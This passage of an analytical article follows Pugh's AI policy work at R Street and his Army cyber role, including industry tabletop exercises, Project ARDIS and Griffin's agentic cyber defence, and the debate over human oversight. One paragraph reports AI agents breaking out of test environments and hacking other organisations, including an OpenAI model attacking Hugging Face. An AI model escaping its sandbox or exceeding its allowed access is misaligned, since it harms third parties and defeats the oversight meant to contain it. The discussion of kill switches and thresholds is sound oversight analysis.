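R Street's working group article had given a fair account of the appeal of licensing. A company would have to test a high-risk system, disclose harmful incidents and let an independent auditor examine it before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices. The objection was that delays and compliance costs would fall hardest on small American companies and newcomers. Pugh and Wong added that hostile states would keep misusing AI whatever rules Americans followed. Broad restrictions might also cover machine-learning tools that have long helped defenders spot intrusions.

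The point about cost is a good argument against licensing everyone who builds AI, but a much weaker one against rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models and can afford to comply. Preferring security to "safety" also does not settle whether rules should be voluntary. Researchers at RAND described several ways to improve AI security, including a form of self-regulation and standards that the government would enforce on developers of high-risk models.

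Pugh and Wong did want a binding federal law for personal data. They argued that existing data security requirements covered only particular sectors, so some holders of sensitive data probably protected it badly. A careless AI developer could similarly escape voluntary sector frameworks, but Pugh and Wong did not explain why the remedy for AI should be different.

### Data minimization in 2023 and 2025

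In the privacy part of the comments, Pugh and Wong asked for a national law with strong preemption and no provisions specific to AI. They warned that "rigid data-minimization rules" could limit AI, which needs "both more and better data". Two years earlier, Pugh had praised the ADPPA's minimization rule to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a protection against China.

Pugh still supported data minimization. At the 2023 hearing he had already agreed that it should not deprive new technology of the data it needs. In R Street Institute's *Key Data Privacy and Security Priorities for 2025* (2025), Pugh and Steven Ward proposed tighter limits on sensitive information, such as children's and biometric data, and looser rules for ordinary business data. On 27 March 2025, twelve days after the comments to the White House, Pugh answered the House privacy group's request for advice in a letter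 that the R Street Institute (2025) posted. He again listed minimization's security benefits and again warned against a rule too inflexible for "future needs we might not be aware of now".

The statements are compatible, but he changed the emphasis to suit the audience. The ADPPA might well have prevented a company from collecting data to train a model for a use nobody had foreseen, so the bill's rule could be too rigid by the standard of his 2025 letter. Pugh did not say whether he still thought the rule was right. As late as April 2024, he called the draft American Privacy Rights Act "a positive step forward", though he did not give minimization as a reason. According to CSIS's *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*, that draft generally limited companies to processing data needed for a service the customer had requested, with exceptions for purposes such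 as product improvement.

His position fell between those of two other Washington groups. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted minimization removed from the 2024 bill altogether (*How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act*, 2024). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that answered the same House request as Pugh, wanted minimization at the centre of the law, with strong enforcement and freedom for states to go further (EPIC, 2025).

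EPIC later explained why it distrusted weaker limits on data collection. Its witness, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, described a parent who must accept an app's terms, including the use of her data to train AI, or her son can't play soccer. The witness also quoted Connecticut's attorney general, who had called his state's rule "exploitable" because a company can justify unnecessary collection by disclosing it in a privacy notice. This is a serious problem for Pugh's approach, because the laws he recommended to Congress as models, those of Texas, Kentucky and Virginia, also tie the limit to the purposes a company discloses. Pugh himself had written that few people read or understand privacy notices.

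### Overlap with the AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, the month after Pugh left R Street. The plan included several things he and Wong had asked for. It has a section on removing "onerous regulation" and another on encouraging open models, which the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted. In R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, Wong welcomed the cybersecurity provisions in all three of the plan's main parts. The overlap is weak evidence that she and Pugh influenced the plan, since Trump and Vance had promised lighter regulation before the two wrote to them.

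The administration also addressed risks that Pugh and Wong's comments had barely mentioned. The plan covers biosecurity and research into how AI models work internally, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2025) began *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* with a section on federal evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. Pugh and Wong had not asked for such evaluations.

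## Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of the Army, from June 2025

As Principal Cyber Advisor, Pugh has a say in how the Army spends money on cyber operations but does not command troops. Congress created the position in 2020 as an independent office. Its holder must report directly to the Secretary of the Army, brief Congress and have standing at least equal to a three-star general's, according to the U.S. Army. The advisor reviews and certifies the Army's cyber budget, which is probably the job's strongest power. He also has a part in recruiting and training cyber forces, judging their readiness, buying cyber tools and protecting weapon systems.

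Army Cyber Command, led by Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, runs and defends the Army's networks. It has more than 16,500 soldiers, civilians and contractors. Pugh can argue for an AI project and look for funding, but the command is responsible for making it work.

### Appointment and succession at R Street

Pugh was appointed Principal Cyber Advisor on 16 June 2025, according to Lacdan's *Army's new cyber advisor sets tone for priorities* (2025). He was the third person to hold the post and the first presidential appointee. Army officials had chosen his predecessors, according to Breaking Defense's *New Army PCA wants more AI-enabled cyber at the edge* (2025). Pugh followed Michael Sulmeyer, who left in 2024 and became the Defense Department's first head of cyber policy.

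R Street does not seem to have appointed a new director for the cybersecurity team Pugh left. The closest to a successor is Mark Dalton, a former chief engineer for undersea warfare cybersecurity at a Navy research centre, who leads R Street's technology and cybersecurity work. But R Street Institute's *Mark Dalton* page lists him as already responsible for both subjects in April 2025, two months before Pugh left. By March 2026, R Street was describing Haiman Wong, Pugh's co-author on AI policy, as a fellow of its technology and innovation programme, in its *Statement responding to the Trump administration's new National Cybersecurity Strategy*. R Street had probably folded the cybersecurity team into that larger programme.

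By December 2026, the Army's page about Pugh's office carried a message from an acting Secretary, Adam Telle. Pugh was still in the post and had apparently outlasted Dan Driscoll, who was Secretary when he got the job. Pugh had thanked Driscoll and President Trump at the time in a social media post that MeriTalk quoted.

### The AI tabletop exercises

Two months after he started, Pugh told Breaking Defense that the Army was doing well with AI in its service-wide systems. He wanted more of it in defensive and offensive cyber operations, for example to detect malicious code. He thought the main obstacle was that so many Army offices had their own AI programmes, which made it hard to know who was researching or testing what, and therefore to direct money to the right projects. The next month he said that a company with a useful new tool should be able to get it to soldiers and "test it in weeks",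 as Minton (2025) reported in *Army's principal cyber advisor says cyber key to preparing for future fight*.

In September 2025 Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives for a tabletop exercise on AI, to try out a way of getting advice from industry quickly. The exercise led to Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which has three parts: supplying AI models to units in the field, automating the Army's planning and budgeting, and managing its supply chains. Pugh's office then copied the tabletop format for cyber defence.

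The second exercise took place at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 and lasted half a day. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* named twelve companies and mentioned two more that wanted to stay anonymous, which matches the Army's count of 14 executives. In August DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* put the number at 15, probably in error, since another report of the same talk by Pugh quotes him as saying 14.

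The scenario was set in 2027. A crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks, and the enemy was using AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than a human could keep up. The Army asked the executives which existing products could help and how to protect a network that mixes old and new systems, some much better maintained than others.

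The event was less rigorous than the press's term "wargame" suggests. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Nobody played out the attack step by step, so the Army could learn what the companies offered and what had gone wrong for them, but not whether any of their tools would have stopped the fictional enemy. Many of the companies sell cyber defences, so they had a commercial reason to say that existing products were ready.

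Pugh had wanted existing products from the start, telling reporters that the Army had no time for long acquisition pipelines and could adapt what industry already had. The plan was to buy some of the tools quickly, with money set aside beforehand, and give them to two cyber defence units for testing. Army Cyber Command would run pilots of 30 to 90 days. But Eubank came away with a list of 19 things to think about or improve, and none of them was a product. He was more concerned with the workforce, the organisation and how much risk to accept from AI agents.

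### Project ARDIS

By August 2026 the Army had a programme to follow up the exercise. *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, published by the military technology association AFCEA, called it Project ARDIS. Others have written ARDCS or ARDS, and Pugh used ARDS in a written statement that October. His office had picked out about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three areas of work, all of which use agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions towards a goal rather than only reporting or advising.

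Project Griffin is the best documented of the three. The Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can follow. Griffin's agents would read that data, identify attacks and respond to them, which might mean temporarily blocking some traffic or repairing vulnerable software.

Panoptic Junction is an older AI system, begun under President Biden. Pugh said that it "does a really good job of identifying potential threats", and he wanted it to act on them too. He also mentioned deception agents, but did not specify the kind of deception. Security companies use the term for AI that feeds false information to attackers. At the April exercise, participants had discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents.

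The third area would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. Pugh calls these purple teams, a term for groups that combine attackers, who look for weaknesses, and defenders, who fix them. This is probably the least risky of the three projects if the agents only inspect and report, because a mistaken finding would waste an analyst's time rather than cut off a working system, as a mistaken response could.

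In Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says* (2026), Pugh said he wanted a monthly report on each project, with everyone who could remove an obstacle in the same room. He thought this would keep the work from losing out to the next new priority. He also wanted dedicated money for AI in cyber defence, because Army Cyber Command could not pay for it from its operating budget alone. He did not give a figure, but said some of the money might come from outside the Army, since other services often share the same tools.

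### The choice of companies for Griffin

The Army published its request for Griffin on 20 August 2026 and asked for short proposals by 27 August. It received more than 100. Pugh said at a conference on 12 October that the Army had cut them to ten and then to two, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In the last week of October, the Army announced that it had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, for a pilot worth $2.6 million in all, Jon Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

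Amazon Web Services had taken part in the April exercise. World Wide Technology was not among the twelve companies that agreed to be named. The competition drew more than 100 proposals, so it was clearly open to companies that had not been at the Pentagon in April.

In his statement on the awards, Pugh said the Army would adopt tools "to detect, divert and deceive threat actors". He called them "SI-enabled", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The term does not indicate how capable Griffin's agents are.

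The Army has not published any measured results from Griffin, from the rest of ARDIS or from the tools it planned to test in two units. Griffin's lack of results is unsurprising because the Army had only just chosen the companies. The tests in the two units should have had time to produce results if they began on schedule. To judge any of these tools, an outsider would need to know at least how many real attacks the agents stopped, how often they acted against harmless activity, and how they compared with human analysts working on the same data. The Army may well keep these figures secret because they would also help attackers.

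Without them, Pugh's case that AI favours defenders is hard to check. He acknowledged in August 2026 that people disagreed about which side AI helps more, and then said, "I think it has to be more advantageous for defenders." This sounds more like a statement of what the Army needs than a finding. He had been making a similar argument since his time at R Street.

### Human oversight of AI in cyber defence

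In his first public statement on AI as an Army official, Pugh told Breaking Defense in August 2025 that AI could speed up people's work and automate some of it, but that at some point "a human should be the actual decision maker". He presented this as his own view, not the Army's. He also said that AI should not be replacing people "yet".

Pugh saw a risk in AI systems finding and fixing software flaws without asking anyone, saying "you can envision it going the wrong way". He suggested that the AI should flag a flaw for a human operator before patching it. He did not say what might go wrong, but a bad patch can break the program it was meant to protect, and other systems on a military network may depend on that program.

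In April 2026, two days after the exercise, he asked reporters, "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" He thought the Army might have "a different risk appetite" under a flood of attacks in a conflict than it had in peacetime. In August he described Griffin's agents as responding with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He added that there were "different levels of policy and legal questions around that", but did not say what they were.

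Over that year Pugh went from generally preferring that humans make decisions to treating that as something the Army might relax. He has not said that he dropped his earlier view, and it was probably never absolute. He did not answer his own question in April, and in August full autonomy was still only a possibility. Before he had any part in writing such rules, he and Wong had asked, at R Street, for federal guidance on where humans should keep oversight of AI in critical systems.

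Eubank was blunter at the April briefing, where he said that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic against agentic AI and asked how the Army could stop being "limited by human speed". He thought the Army would fall further behind than it realised if AI only assisted people. His staff, not Pugh's, took on developing a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much freedom to give AI agents as the danger grows.

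In October Eubank described how his command was handling agents it had built. They started in a sandbox, a closed test environment. People checked their work, retrained them and gradually let them onto the Army's real network, with fewer restrictions as they learned. He said that so far none had strayed. This is encouraging, but it is the commander's own account, and these agents have narrow jobs. Griffin's agents are a separate project, though Eubank's command will run them too.

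The main argument for autonomy is speed. If an attacker's software can find and exploit a weakness within minutes, a defender who must wait for a person to approve each response will often be too late. Adding analysts helps only a little, because each one still has to read the alert and decide. This is a strong argument for letting software take actions that are quick and easy to reverse, such as briefly blocking suspicious traffic.

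The argument for acting quickly is weaker for actions that are harder to reverse, because speed also makes mistakes worse. An agent that mistakes normal activity for an attack could shut down many healthy systems before anyone noticed, and an enemy who understood the agent might provoke it into doing so. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict, but that is also when losing its own networks to a false alarm would do the most harm.

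Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned in August that poorly protected agents would also give attackers something new to exploit. By then, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to DefenseScoop. In one case, an OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sok called it a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it.

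The Army's request for Griffin addresses some of these worries. The system must distinguish real threats from false ones and record everything it does. Officials must be able to set the confidence level required for each kind of action. The system must also have a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds, at least for the higher levels of response, and a way to undo its commands.

These requirements are sensible, and the adjustable thresholds offer a compromise between Pugh's 2025 view and Eubank's impatience. People would decide in advance what the agents may do on their own, and would still approve the rest one by one. But the stop switch can only prevent actions that have not happened yet, and reversing a command cannot make up for an hour without a supply system. The possible responses also include patching software, which Pugh had wanted a human to look at first, and whether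 a human still will depends on where the Army sets the thresholds.

Pugh's distinction between peace and conflict would also be difficult to apply. Foreign hackers probe American networks every day, and they may break in long before a war to prepare an attack for it. If agents are to have more freedom in a conflict, someone has to declare that one has started, perhaps during an attack that is already moving too fast for people to follow.
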